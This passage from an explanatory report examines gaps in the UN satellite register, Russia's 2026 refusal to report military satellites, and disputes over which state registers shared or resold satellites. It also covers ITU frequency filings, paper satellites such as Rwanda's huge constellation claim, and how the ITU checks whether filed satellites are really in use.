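Several of the other groups include satellites that nobody had a clear duty to register. Thirty-two of the out-of-scope objects were early American satellites that had fallen back to Earth before the UN first asked for reports, in 1961. Eleven more were waiting aboard the International Space Station or another vehicle for release. The disputed cases mostly involve international organizations and companies with ties to more than one country, where each possible State of registry could say that another should register the satellite.

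Of the 20 objects that were probably omitted deliberately, eight were Soviet, eight Chinese, three American and one South African. Six of the Soviet objects were planetary probes that never left Earth orbit, and the Soviet government did not want to acknowledge the failures. Two of the American objects were maneuvering spacecraft that the US catalogue listed as debris.

"Evasion" describes about one in 25 of the satellites missing from the register, and about one in 380 of all those launched. These are outsiders' judgments about motive, and McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani call the reasons "suspected" in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*. They put a question mark beside four American military satellites whose omission they had classed as an error. If those four omissions and every late or intermittent filing were deliberate, the total would be 104, or 22 percent of the missing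 satellites. Even on this very suspicious reading, most of the gaps have other causes.

This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. McDowell could list only satellites that someone had noticed, so a perfectly hidden one would not be among the 469. The closest case on the list is PROWLER, a rumored American satellite from 1990 that amateur observers have written about. The count also treats any registration as compliance, so USA 197 counts as registered despite its misleading registered orbit. A government that wants to conceal what a satellite does has more reason to register it vaguely than to omit it, and the 93.8 percent figure includes many vaguely registered satellites.

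### Russia stops reporting

Until recently Russia was one of the more reliable States at reporting at least the existence of its satellites. The Soviet Union sent its first announcement to the UN in March 1962, the same month as the United States. In 2017 Jakhu and colleagues assigned 326 satellites long overdue for registration to their probable launching States, including 114 to the United States, 34 to China and only 27 to Russia and the Soviet Union combined.

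The change began with a domestic law that had a different main purpose. The law apparently originated in a bill that the lower house of Russia's parliament passed at first reading in November 2024. To put the records in order, the bill would let the state space corporation Roscosmos collect data on all satellites launched by Russian companies. Russia's national register held 172 spacecraft at the time, but in practice there were many more, according to *Роскосмос берёт под контроль все российские спутники* (www1.ru, 2024).

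President Putin signed Federal Law No. 206-FZ on July 7, 2025. TASS's *Private space operators obliged to report launches to Roscosmos* reported that day that the law requires private operators to tell Roscosmos about planned and completed launches. It exempts state-owned spacecraft operated by the Defense Ministry or its subordinate organizations. TASS describes the law as covering only reports to Roscosmos and does not mention the UN. But the exemption gives Russia's space authorities a reason to have no official information about military satellites, and therefore none to pass on to the UN.

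The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to TASS and Militarnyi. In RussianSpaceWeb's log, Russia's first launch after that date was the Soyuz that carried Kosmos-2600 and eight other military satellites on February 5. Kosmos-2600 was the first omission under the new policy, and the other eight must also be missing, because Russia's report for February lists no military satellites.

Russia stated in UN document ST/SG/SER.E/1335, dated August 28, 2026, that it would no longer provide information about government spacecraft operated by the Defense Ministry. This seems to have reached the public only three months later, when McDowell posted about it on November 30. Before the announcement, an outsider would have had trouble telling the missing entry for Kosmos-2600 from an ordinary delay.

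Russia has probably left out more satellites already or will do so. RussianSpaceWeb lists three further military launches in April 2026: a Meridian communications satellite, a group of eight satellites, and at least one more on an Angara rocket. If Russia applies its policy to all of them, it will have left out at least 19 satellites launched in the first four months of the year. McDowell and colleagues found 20 probably deliberate omissions by all countries up to the end of 2016.

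The April Meridian satellite shows how much information the register is losing. In 2006, Russia reported the first Meridian's full orbit, rocket and launch site. By 2025, Russia's entries for military satellites contained only a name, a date, a stock phrase and an orbit that no satellite could maintain, and under the new policy there will be no entry at all.

The greater loss is Russia's formal acknowledgment of ownership. Each of the 2025 notices listed its satellites as "under the jurisdiction and control of the Russian Federation", a statement that Russia could not easily take back. Perek thought such acknowledgment was the register's greatest value, ahead of listing or identifying satellites. On that view, Russia has withdrawn the most useful part of what it still supplied.

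The refusal is also part of a wider Russian move toward secrecy about launches. RussianSpaceWeb reports that during 2026 Roscosmos and the Defense Ministry published far less about planned launches, and sometimes withheld even the time of a launch after it had taken place.

### Whether the refusal breaks the treaty

McDowell called the decision a violation of the Registration Convention and a break with 60 years of policy. Lapointe (2026), in *Russia Breaks International Law by Refusing to Disclose Military Satellites*, agreed that it was a violation. Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, refers to a 50-year agreement; the 60-year figure includes the years of voluntary reporting before the Convention. The charge of a violation looks right, although the Convention's text gives Russia slightly more grounds for argument than the headlines suggest.

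Under Article II, a state that launches an object into Earth orbit "shall register" it in a national registry, and under Article IV the State of registry "shall furnish" the five items to the UN. Neither article exempts military satellites. Eight years before the refusal, Jakhu and colleagues also read the duty as covering every space object regardless of its purpose, explicitly including military ones.

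Russia's best textual argument would start from Article IV, which covers only objects "carried on its registry". Article II lets each state decide the contents of its registry and the conditions for maintaining it. Russia might therefore say that its military satellites are not on the registry, so it has nothing to report.

That would still leave Russia in breach of the convention. If the satellites are on no Russian registry, Russia has failed to register them as Article II requires. If the Defense Ministry keeps its own registry that satisfies Article II, the satellites are on it, and Article IV requires Russia to report them. Article II lets a state decide what its registry contains, but that freedom could hardly extend to leaving out whole classes of satellite, because the word "shall" in the same article would then have no effect. The preamble also describes the UN register as mandatory.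 Outsiders can't easily see which of the two duties Russia is failing to meet, because UNOOSA gives no web address for Russia's national registry.

Russia can't rely on the loose deadline either. A slow state can always say that reporting has not yet been practicable, but Russia has announced that it will not report at all.

Russia's stated justification is its own law, but Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. Law 206-FZ also doesn't seem to require the breach. As TASS and Militarnyi describe it, the law relieves the military of reporting to Roscosmos, but the government could still have the Defense Ministry give the five items directly to Russia's mission in Vienna. News reports of the filing mention no argument from Russia about what the Registration Convention means.

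Russia could also have left the Convention lawfully, since Article XI allows any party to withdraw on a year's written notice. If Russia had given notice when it adopted the law in July 2025, the treaty duty would have ended in the summer of 2026, before it filed the document announcing its refusal. It has remained a party. Jakhu and colleagues argue that even a state outside the Convention has a duty under customary law to report its launches, because so many states have followed the 1961 General Assembly resolution in the belief that it binds them. That duty is easier to dispute than the treaty duty, and a state that left the Convention would surely dispute it.

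### What Russia said in 2015

Eleven years earlier, Russia was on the other side of this argument. In February 2015 it submitted a working paper, *Considerations regarding the modalities of consolidating the understanding* (2015), to the UN's committee on outer space, complaining about states that intentionally did not register their satellites. Russia also objected to states that reported a low parking orbit for a satellite that stayed there only briefly on its way to geostationary orbit. It named no country, but that practice closely resembles the American one that Jakhu and colleagues later documented.

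In its paper, Russia accepted that information about a satellite's function and movements could touch on national security interests. But it warned that undeclared satellites could cause incidents or even conflicts, and concluded that "there can be no credible justification for deliberate evasion of registration".

Russia's 2015 complaint had merit. The United States was registering some classified satellites with orbital data that was useless to other operators, and had left a few satellites out of the register. But poor American compliance does not release Russia from its own duties, and most of the American satellites in question did have an entry acknowledging them. Russia's 2025 entries listed perigees deep in the atmosphere, which is much the same defect it had complained of, and the 2026 policy goes further than the American practice did.

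The working paper and decades of entries that openly named the Defense Ministry would make it hard for Russia to claim now that it had always understood military satellites to be exempt, although a working paper is not a binding interpretation of a treaty.

In the paper, Russia also argued that states would be unlikely to accept higher reporting standards while others deliberately kept omitting satellites. A government that doesn't want to report its own military satellites can now make the same argument about Russia.

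## Who answers for a satellite when several states could

Russia's military satellites clearly belong to Russia. Commercial satellites can be harder to assign to a state, because the owner, the operator and the launch site may be in different countries, and each government may have reason to think that another should register the satellite.

A satellite can have several launching States, because buying a launch and providing the launch site both count. But it can have only one State of registry, because two governments with equal authority over it could give its operator conflicting orders.

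*The need to improve registration practices* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) points out that the space treaties tie responsibility to a state's "national activities", liability to the launch and jurisdiction to registration. One state often meets all three tests, but different states can meet different ones, and no treaty defines "national activities".

Article II of the Registration Convention requires the launching states to "jointly determine" which of them will register the object. It sets no deadline, names no default state if they fail to agree, and gives nobody the power to decide for them. The launching states may also make a separate agreement about jurisdiction and control, so the state named in the register may have given some of its authority to another.

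### When each state looks to another

Intelsat and Inmarsat, whose satellites make up more than half of the disputed cases in McDowell's count, began as international organizations that ran communications satellites for their member governments. The Convention lets such an organization accept the treaty's obligations and keep its own registry, as the European Space Agency has done since 1978. Intelsat and Inmarsat never did, so one of their members had to register their satellites for them. The United States, where Intelsat had its headquarters, registered all of Intelsat's satellites until 1981 and then stopped. The United Kingdom, which hosted Inmarsat, acknowledged to the UN that Inmarsat's satellites existed but denied being their launching State or State of registry. The Netherlands denied being the State of registry for the satellites of New Skies, a Dutch company spun off from Intelsat.

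These denials have some basis in the text. Hosting an organization's head office is not the same as launching a satellite, and the definition refers to a *state* that procures a launch, but here an organization or a company had signed the contract. However, if private purchases never counted, a state could avoid being a launching State by leaving its satellites to private companies and having them launched abroad. That would be odd under treaties that make states answer for private activities in space.

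The British and Dutch statements implied that the country providing the launch should register the satellites. For several of the satellites that was France, because they flew on Ariane rockets from French Guiana. France, however, said in a reply published by the United Nations that the launch operator's contracts include a clause under which the customer's state is to declare and register the satellite. Either rule would work if every country used it, but here each government could say that another was responsible. The contract clause was also a weak safeguard, since a customer can't make its government register anything.

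France was more accommodating toward Eutelsat, a European satellite organization. It agreed to register Eutelsat's satellites, even those launched from foreign territory on foreign rockets, until Eutelsat was eligible to register them itself. A similar agreement would probably have been enough for Intelsat and Inmarsat too.

China's default is the opposite of France's. Under rules China adopted in 2001, the Chinese company that sells a launch to a foreign customer enters the satellite in China's national registry. China has registered a Nigerian communications satellite, NigComSat, and ten satellites of the American Iridium network that had long been missing from the UN register. This policy leaves fewer satellites unregistered, but it can give China formal jurisdiction over satellites that other countries' companies own and run.

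Records can link a satellite to different states, as they did for the two Latinsat satellites launched in 2002. Their ITU filings made them part of an Argentine network, but an American company owned and operated them. Neither country had registered them when McDowell reviewed the case, and he eventually counted them as American.

Two states sometimes register the same satellite. France and Germany both registered the two Symphonie communications satellites, although the Convention allows only one State of registry. This did little harm between two friendly governments.

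In 2007 the UN General Assembly tried to reduce both problems with resolution 62/101. It recommended that states agree on a State of registry before launch and ask launch companies to direct their customers to the appropriate government for registration. The resolution isn't binding, and it has no rule for who must register a satellite if the states can't agree.

Some governments have considered letting the launching country register a satellite "on behalf of" the customer's state, with that state's consent. COPUOS's *Overview and final summary by the Chair of the Working Group* (2022), a digest of replies to the UN's committee on outer space, records divided views. Supporters thought this could get information into the register sooner. Critics worried that states would use it to escape their own duty to register, and that it would blur who had jurisdiction. The critics seem to have the better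 case unless the entry clearly states which government accepts jurisdiction.

### How governments choose

Officials who took part in UNOOSA's 2023 stakeholder study agreed that every state involved in a launch is a launching State, but disagreed about how to choose which one registers the satellite. Many said it should be the state whose people "have their hands on the joystick", meaning the state from which someone controls the satellite. One country had used that test, then changed its law to choose the state with authority over whoever controls the satellite. Other officials gave weight to who had licensed the satellite, paid for it, or could supervise its operator. Ownership and effective control were among the most common criteria.

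Those two criteria can conflict. Some governments would not normally register a satellite owned by one of their companies but run from abroad by another, because they could not supervise the operator. Others would register a satellite only if they were a launching State, however much control they had over it. The definition of a launching State also varies slightly by language. Officials from Spanish-speaking countries noted that their text translates "procures" with a verb meaning "promotes", which could cover more states.

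Countries with launch sites usually try to persuade the customer's government to register the satellite. A few have reluctantly registered one themselves, as a "registration of last resort" to avoid leaving an "orphan satellite". Some have standing agreements with other governments that settle who registers the satellites from every launch. Without such an agreement, it can be hard even to find the right official, especially if a university or company has bought a launch that its own government knows little about.

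Several officials explained why their countries had left satellites unregistered. Some had expected another state to register them, and others did not think their country was a launching State. Some thought their country had no obligation because students had built the satellite or because it had already fallen back to Earth. The Convention has no exception for student satellites, and a short life in orbit does not obviously cancel a duty that arises at launch.

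A few countries keep a *supplementary registry* for satellites they have some connection to, though they are not the State of registry. A country might list a foreign satellite launched from its territory, or one it has sold but still operates. Listing a satellite does not give the country jurisdiction over it under the Outer Space Treaty, but the list could help a victim find the owner. Most of the officials had never heard of the idea.

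UNOOSA followed the study with a guide for governments, which its page *Resources and Reference Material for States & Organizations* lists among the results of a project that ended in September 2025. The slides that introduce UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) divide the work into establishing a registry, maintaining it, reporting to the UN and adapting to new activities. They recommend coordination before launch, a named contact at each operator, and updates when a satellite changes hands or re-enters the atmosphere. Following this advice would prevent many accidental omissions, but the toolkit is only guidance and can't force two unwilling governments to agree.

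According to the slides, 19,928 of about 21,750 functional objects were registered, or roughly 91.5 percent. UNOOSA's 2026 figure was much lower, at about 85 percent, perhaps because many recent satellites were still awaiting registration. In 2023 the office had counted 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000. On those figures, states had registered roughly 90 percent of the satellites launched from 2017 to 2023, so the 78 percent estimate derived from the 2026 figure is probably too low for those years.

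As a stronger incentive, Masson-Zwaan and colleagues suggest that countries admit a foreign satellite company to their markets only if the relevant launching State registers the company's satellites. Unlike the Convention, this would give the company a reason to press its own government. It would have little effect on an operator with no customers abroad.

### When a satellite changes hands in orbit

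Buying a satellite in orbit does not make the buyer's country a launching State. *Real-Time Challenges for the Registration Regime* (Exarchou, Vastaroucha and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual rule as "once a launching State, always a launching State". The seller's country therefore stays liable for damage caused by a satellite it may no longer be able to control.

If two countries were both launching States of a satellite from the start, they can agree to transfer its registration from one to the other. Britain transferred its registrations of Hong Kong satellites to China when it handed over the territory in 1997.

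Registration is harder to settle when the buyer's country had no part in the launch. The Convention defines the State of registry as a launching State, which seems to exclude the buyer's country. Some of the governments whose replies COPUOS collected read it that way. Another called the question open and favored reading the Convention to allow the transfer, arguing that the wording does not rule it out and that later practice can help settle what a treaty means. Only 13 states replied, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them, so the replies are weak evidence of what the main launching countries would accept.

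At least one satellite's registration has passed to a state that does not appear to have had any role in its launch. Britain had registered Marcopolo 1, a television satellite, but in 1999 the registration passed to Sweden after a Swedish buyer acquired the satellite and renamed it Sirius. One uncontested transfer doesn't make a rule, but it suggests that the legal obstacle to such transfers is smaller in practice than on paper.

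Hörl and Hermida (2003), in *Change of Ownership, Change of Registry*, argue that jurisdiction can pass to such a country under the existing treaties. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Article II lets the launching States make agreements among themselves about jurisdiction and control.
2. Nothing in it stops them from giving up all of those rights, or from giving them to an outsider.
3. General treaty law allows states to create rights and duties for a third state if that state consents, and it must accept duties in writing.

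So the transfer needs the agreement of every launching State and written acceptance by the new State. Hörl and Hermida cite Canada's sale of two Anik C satellites to Argentina as an example, but think there have been too few transfers to create a customary rule.

Their argument is plausible for jurisdiction, but it does not make the new country a launching State, and only a launching State can be the State of registry. The register might therefore still list the old country after the new one had taken over jurisdiction. Resolution 62/101 offers a partial remedy by asking states to report the date of the change, the new owner or operator, and any new orbital position or function. UNOOSA's registration form has a separate part for these details, which would at least let an outsider see whom to contact.

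Because a launching State remains liable for a satellite after it is sold, it has good reason to control sales. Belgian law requires a minister's approval before effective control of a satellite passes to someone else. One government in the UNOOSA study asks the seller for a letter from the foreign buyer promising that the buyer's state will register the satellite and notify the UN. Another government had learned of a sale only after the companies made it, and was still discussing what to do.

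A company can also keep its satellite and move its headquarters to another country. The launching States stay the same, and so does the State of registry unless the governments agree otherwise. The new home country probably becomes responsible for what the company does from then on. Whether it also registers the satellite depends largely on its own law, since some countries register a satellite only if they are one of its launching States, while others are more flexible.

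Exarchou and colleagues consider a hypothetical sale of an unregistered satellite. A company in state S launches the satellite from S, but S never registers it. The company then sells it in orbit to a company in state T. While maneuvering to avoid one collision, the satellite hits another satellite belonging to state U. They conclude that S alone is liable and that T also escapes responsibility, although T's company was in control.

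That conclusion understates T's responsibility and may overstate U's chance of compensation. The same paper acknowledges earlier that T, as the buyer's state, is responsible for its company under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, and the missing registration would not end that responsibility. To recover from S, U must show fault by S or someone S is responsible for, and S could argue that it is no longer responsible for a satellite run by a foreign company. If a claims commission agreed, U might recover nothing from S, and it could not claim from T under the Liability Convention because T is not a launching State.

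### Equipment on someone else's satellite

A *hosted payload* is one party's equipment carried on another party's satellite or rocket stage. States normally register only the carrier. This follows fairly naturally from the Convention, whose definition of a space object includes its component parts. The carrier's State of registry has jurisdiction over the whole object, including the foreign equipment attached to it. The equipment's owner retains title, because Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty provides that being in space does not affect ownership.

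The definition could also make the country of a component's owner a launching State. If a component part counts as a space object, someone who pays to send one up has arguably procured the launch of a space object. States have not settled this point.

The Rubin payloads, a series of small German experiments, show how difficult it is to count such equipment. Several stayed attached to spent rocket stages. McDowell listed four of these as separate satellites because nothing else on the stage was working. Another Rubin shared its stage with Mozhaets-5, a satellite Russia had registered. McDowell left that Rubin out because the arrangement was hard to distinguish from an ordinary satellite carrying experiments from several countries. The German hardware was much the same, but whether it needed its own entry depended on what else was attached to the stage.

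States have treated the parts of the International Space Station even less consistently. By 2011 they had registered most of the pressurized modules, where astronauts live and work, but almost none of the trusses that hold the station together. Canada's two-tonne robotic arm was registered, but 16-tonne truss sections were not. The United States registered two equipment carriers as one item but left out two similar ones. Russia mentioned its Pirs module only in a comment on the entry for the spacecraft that delivered it.

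These gaps matter little on the station because the partner governments have a separate agreement. It lets them transfer ownership of equipment in orbit but requires the other partners' consent before any of it goes to an outsider. The parties to an ordinary hosted-payload arrangement could also settle such questions by contract, but the contract would usually be private. The UN register would show only the carrier and its general function, even if the hosted equipment were, say, a set of processors.

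### One satellite and four states

Suppose a company in state A owns a sensor and pays a company in state B to carry it on that company's satellite. The company in B buys a launch from state C, and a contractor in state D operates the satellite. All four states have joined the treaties, and B registers the satellite by agreement with C.

| State | Launching State? | Responsible for | Liable for damage? | Jurisdiction over the satellite? |
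|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, owner of the sensor | Arguably | Its company's use of the sensor | Only if it is a launching State | No |
| B, owner of the satellite | Yes, on the usual reading | Its company's satellite business | Yes | Yes, as State of registry |
| C, launch site | Yes | The launch | Yes | No |
| D, home of the operator | No | The contractor's operation of the satellite | Not under the Liability Convention | No, only over the contractor |

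If the satellite falls on a house, the victim's government does not have to prove fault. It can claim the full amount from B or C, and whichever pays can ask the other to contribute. It could also claim from A, but A could reasonably argue that it had only bought space on a satellite.

Liability for a collision in orbit is harder to establish. If the contractor in D ignores a warning and the satellite hits another, the contractor is at fault, but D is not a launching State. The victim would have to show that B was also responsible for the contractor, perhaps because the contractor was working for B's company. The victim might also accuse D of failing to supervise the contractor under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but that claim would fall outside the Liability Convention and its claims commission.

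Suppose the sensor breaks a rule and someone needs to turn it off. As the State of registry, B can order the shutdown, but the people who can send the command are in D, so B may need D's help to enforce the order. A can pressure the sensor's owner, but the owner may have no direct link to the satellite. Legal authority therefore doesn't guarantee that a state can shut the sensor off, even when everyone has registered correctly.

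The same arrangement could easily leave a satellite that no State registers. B might decline to register it because the operator is abroad. C might say that it only provided the launch. D controls the satellite but is not a launching State. Each position resembles one real governments have taken.

If no state registers the satellite, B and C have broken the Registration Convention. They are still liable, and all four states remain responsible for their own national activities. Article VI does not mention registration, although Exarchou and colleagues describe it as the basis for responsibility as well as for jurisdiction. It would be strange if a state could escape responsibility by breaking another treaty.

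Jurisdiction is less clear. *Registration of Space Objects*, by Tăiatu and Hobe in the International Institute of Space Law's introduction to the subject, treats registration as the step that extends a state's authority to an object outside its territory, as it does for ships and aircraft. On that view, which seems to fit Article VIII best, no state has jurisdiction over an unregistered satellite itself.

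D can still regulate a contractor in its territory and order it to switch the satellite off, and A and B can regulate their own companies, so the gap is narrower than it sounds. The uncertainty is mainly about the satellite itself, such as whose permission another country would need to remove it from orbit, or which country's law would govern a dispute between the owners of the sensor and the satellite. One proposal would apply the law of the borrower's country to disputes over loans secured on an unregistered satellite.

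B or C could also close the gap later by registering the satellite, since both remain launching States permanently. D could not register it on the strict reading of the Convention, although it is the state best placed to control the satellite.

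## Disputed orbital slots and satellites that exist only on paper

States leave some real satellites out of the UN register, and they submit ITU filings for far more satellites than they are likely to launch. A filing gives a government a place in the queue for radio frequencies years before it has to produce a satellite. A *paper satellite* exists only as an ITU filing. It may be a sincere plan that never found funding or an attempt to hold a valuable orbital position until somebody pays for it, and the filings for both look much the same.

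The competition began in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, where a satellite matches Earth's rotation and so appears to stay still in the sky. Room is limited because satellites close together on the same frequencies would interfere with each other. Governments claim positions, called orbital slots, and the frequencies to use in them.

### How a filing becomes a right

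The process comes from the Radio Regulations, a treaty that ITU members revise every three or four years. Allison (2023), in *ITU's Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration*, explains that the treaty sets aside some frequencies and slots so that every country can use them later, but leaves most to whoever files first. A first-come filing goes through five steps:

1. *Advance publication.* The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau an outline of the planned network or, in some cases, goes straight to a detailed coordination request. The Bureau publishes it in a circular that appears every two weeks.
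2. *Coordination.* Governments with earlier claims check whether the new network could interfere with theirs, including networks they have not built yet. The newcomer negotiates with those it might affect.
3. *Notification.* The government gives the Bureau the final frequencies and orbit, pays the ITU's fees, and supplies "due diligence" information about the actual satellite, such as its manufacturer and launch company.
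4. *Recording.* If the filing conforms to the rules, the Bureau enters the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register, or Master Register.
5. *Bringing into use.* The operator puts a satellite in the notified orbit that can work on those frequencies.

The government has seven years from the Bureau's receipt of the first filing to notify the frequencies and bring them into use. Other governments must then take the recorded frequencies into account when they assign their own. The government keeps this right only while it uses the frequencies. If a satellite stops operating for six months or more, the government has to tell the Bureau, and it has three years to resume use.

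The Bureau cancels filings that miss their deadline. One ITU circular lists networks whose seven years ended in the first half of 2025, apparently without a notification having arrived. But a network gets its priority from the filing, long before there is a satellite. Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, notes that later applicants have to coordinate with an earlier one even if it has done nothing since filing. A government can therefore hold its place for most of the seven years with documents alone.

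### Deadlines for large constellations

The seven-year limit suited geostationary networks, which often need only one satellite, but was a poor fit for constellations of thousands. Until 2019, the rules did not define what it meant to bring a constellation into use. At that year's conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, ITU members decided that one satellite was enough if it flew in one of the notified orbital planes and could work on all the notified frequencies. Delegates recognized that this might be too low a bar, but seven years also seemed too short to launch a whole constellation, so they added three later deadlines for large communications constellations. If a constellation misses one, the Bureau reduces its entry.

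| Years elapsed | Share of the constellation in orbit | FCC deadline for SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | One satellite | November 25, 2033 |
| 9 | 10% | November 25, 2035 |
| 12 | 50% | November 25, 2038 |
| 14 | 100% | November 25, 2040 |

The last column comes from SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved SpaceX's million computing satellites on November 25, 2026, so SpaceX's FCC deadlines fall 7, 9, 12 and 14 years after that date. The ITU counts from the day it receives the filing, often before the national license is granted, so its deadlines for the same satellites may come sooner. Under the FCC's schedule, SpaceX could hold its claim to a million satellites with one in orbit until late 2035, when it would need 100,000.

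Governments can ask the Radio Regulations Board, a 12-member body elected by ITU member states, for more time to bring a satellite into use. The Board grants extensions mainly for *force majeure*, meaning events beyond the government's control, and for delays to other satellites on a shared launch. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that in March the Board gave Japan until September 15 to bring its QZSS-A system into use, because a rocket failure in December had destroyed the satellite Japan planned to use. The Board gave South Korea until October 31 because another satellite on the same launch was delayed. Members dislike adding spare time to extensions, and some were uneasy about the 62 days Japan had included for bad weather until they agreed to describe those days as a launch window.

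In July 2026 the ITU refused the satellite company Globalstar's request for an extension for a French-licensed fleet, according to SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026). Canada had asked the Board in March for an additional extension of the first milestone for its MULTUS system, so at least one government has sought more than one extension of the new deadlines.

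### Equatorial claims and Tonga's slots

In December 1976, a group of equatorial countries including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territories. They argued that the orbit depends on Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below it. They also argued that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation did not apply, because no treaty defines where outer space begins.

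Other states did not accept the claim, and operators went on placing satellites over the equator without asking. The argument from gravity was weak, because every orbit around Earth depends on gravity and most pass over many countries. But the signatories had a fair complaint that the first-come, first-served system let rich countries fill the best positions before poorer ones had a satellite to launch. The ITU later partly addressed this by setting aside slots and frequencies for each country. Colombia has not dropped its claim entirely, and its 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the orbit as part of the country.

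Tonga instead applied for slots through the regular filing queue. In the late 1980s the small Pacific kingdom, which had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary slots to rent to foreign operators. Intelsat objected that this was speculation. Tonga cut its claim and kept six slots, which it marketed through a company called Tongasat.

In 1993 an Indonesian operator moved a satellite to 134 degrees east, a position that Tonga claimed. Indonesia disputed that a country could reserve slots simply to rent them out. The two governments negotiated a settlement later that year. The ITU could record who had filed first but could not move the Indonesian satellite, so the value of Tonga's priority depended largely on what Indonesia would concede.

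Tonga's plan was lawful and partly worked, which showed that filing early could be worthwhile. The ITU later introduced its due diligence requirement and processing fees. Geostationary slots still cause friction. When Oman asked the Board in 2026 for more time to occupy 73.5 degrees east, Papua New Guinea filed its own submission about the request.

### Rwanda's 327,320 satellites

On September 21, 2021, Rwanda filed for two low-orbit constellations, Cinnamon-217 and Cinnamon-937, named after their numbers of orbital planes. Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* reports that the smaller constellation is a subset of the larger. The total of 327,320 satellites is about 19 times the number the world had launched by 2023. Rwanda had launched one satellite, in 2019, with Japan's help.

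The published total of 327,320 satellites is probably wrong. The larger constellation has 27 shells, or groups of orbits with the same tilt, and 26 of them hold 12,960 satellites each, which already adds up to 336,960. If each of the constellation's 937 orbital planes holds the same number of satellites, the total is 337,320, exactly 10,000 more than the widely repeated figure. The difference has had no practical effect because nobody was about to build that many satellites.

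According to Space Intel Report, the filing surprised the heads of the African Union and South African space agencies, and Rwandan officials at first said little about their motives. The head of Rwanda's space agency, Francis Ngabo, told Space in Africa that such filings were needed "to secure the possibility of future satellite launches", which is broadly what a paper filing does. The operator was E-Space, a company associated with the satellite entrepreneur Greg Wyler. It had filed for more than 300,000 satellites through Rwanda and launched three demonstration satellites in May 2022, according to Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023).

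The seven years run until September 2028, and Rwanda does not have to launch anything before then to keep its priority. It is unclear whether any of E-Space's demonstration satellites matched the orbits and frequencies in the filing, or whether Rwanda has reported them to the ITU as bringing it into use. If one qualifying satellite is in place by the deadline, and the milestones for communications constellations apply, Rwanda would need to have ten percent of the constellation, more than 32,000 satellites, in orbit by September 2030. The Bureau will very probably have to reduce the filing or cancel it, but by then Rwanda may have had nine years of priority over later applicants.

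### Proving that a satellite is there

Under No. 13.6 of the Radio Regulations, the Bureau can ask a government for evidence that it is using its frequencies and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, ask the Board to cancel the entry. It began doing this systematically after 2009 because of the spread of paper satellites, first in geostationary orbit and later in lower ones.

The easiest cases are the ones where nobody replies. The period of validity for a Saudi network called KSU_CUBESAT expired in March 2025. The Bureau asked Saudi Arabia to show that the satellite was still working and sent reminders in October and November, but received no reply. The Board cancelled the entry in March 2026. Unlike a true paper satellite, this one had probably existed, and its entry had stayed on file after it stopped working.

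The same meeting considered a harder case from China, which had filed for a constellation called CentiSpace-2 at an altitude of 975 kilometers, with a deadline of September 11, 2025. Six weeks before the deadline, China told the Bureau that it had brought the frequencies into use in 2022 with a satellite named Weili Space-1 S3. The Bureau noticed that the satellite was at about 700 kilometers. It proposed cancelling some of the frequencies and changing the recorded altitude for the rest.

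China replied that the satellite's propulsion system had failed after launch. China had launched ten more satellites in January 2025, which tested their equipment in a low orbit and then climbed by at most 2 kilometers a day. On January 7, 2026, almost four months late, they came close enough to the right altitude to satisfy the Bureau.

The Bureau thought China had acted in good faith and suggested recording the launch date as the date of first use. Two Board members objected that this would reward launching a satellite without getting it to its orbit in time. The Board instead recorded September 11, 2025, the last day allowed. Yvon Henri, one of the two members who objected, had suggested marking this in the register as an administrative date because it matched no actual event.

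The leniency was defensible because the rules set no tolerance for how far such a satellite could be from its notified altitude, and the ten satellites were real and in the right place by the time the Board met. Still, the Master Register now lists a date of first use when, as the Board knew, the satellites were still climbing. This makes the register slightly misleading as a history of what was in orbit.

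The Bureau compared the filing with the satellite's actual orbit and found a difference of 275 kilometers. It also checked Germany's report that a network called COURIER-3 had stopped operating in November 2024, when its two satellites left orbit. The Bureau found that the satellites had strayed more than 100 kilometers from their notified orbit eight months before that, and Germany accepted the earlier date. No comparable check stopped the impossible orbit given for Cosmos-2588 from entering the UN register.

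### More filings than the ITU can process

The Bureau's director, Mario Maniewicz, told the Board in March 2026 that filing fees had cleared an earlier backlog of geostationary paper satellites. The fees are not working for constellations, because wealthy applicants can easily afford them and are competing fiercely with one another. By the end of 2025, one government had filed for 200,000 satellites, and another had promised even more.

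Maniewicz did not name either government. China may be one of them. In June 2026, Forrester reported a Chinese filing for 244,000 satellites, when estimates put the number of Chinese-made satellites in orbit at 1,300 to 1,900. Forrester thought the filing looked "real enough", and China does have constellations in production. But a country that is serious about building thousands of satellites can still file for many more than it will build, because filing for the extra ones costs little.

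The Bureau now takes 14 months to publish a coordination request; the limit is four. It hoped to clear the backlog within 9 to 12 months of new staff starting work. Henri warned that long delays could lead governments and operators to disregard the Radio Regulations altogether. A government facing such a delay may well launch first and coordinate afterward.

In the United States, the FCC is making speculative filing at the ITU easier while discouraging speculation in its own licensing queue. In *Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, an order adopted in July 2026, the agency agreed to send filings to the ITU for companies that have not applied for a satellite license. It said foreign governments commonly do this and that it wanted companies licensed in the United States to have similar flexibility. The order also requires some license holders to post a $10 million bond, which shrinks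 as they launch their satellites and reaches zero once they have launched 90 percent of them. The bond applies only to companies that ask for priority over later applicants in the FCC's annual licensing rounds.

### Comparing the two registers

The ITU's records and the UN register go wrong in opposite directions, mostly because of what a state gains from each.

| | ITU records | UN register |
|---|---|---|
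| What they list | Frequencies and the orbits that go with them | Objects that a state has launched |
| When the state reports | Usually years before launch | After launch |
| Which state reports | The one that files for the operator, which may not be a launching State | The State of registry |
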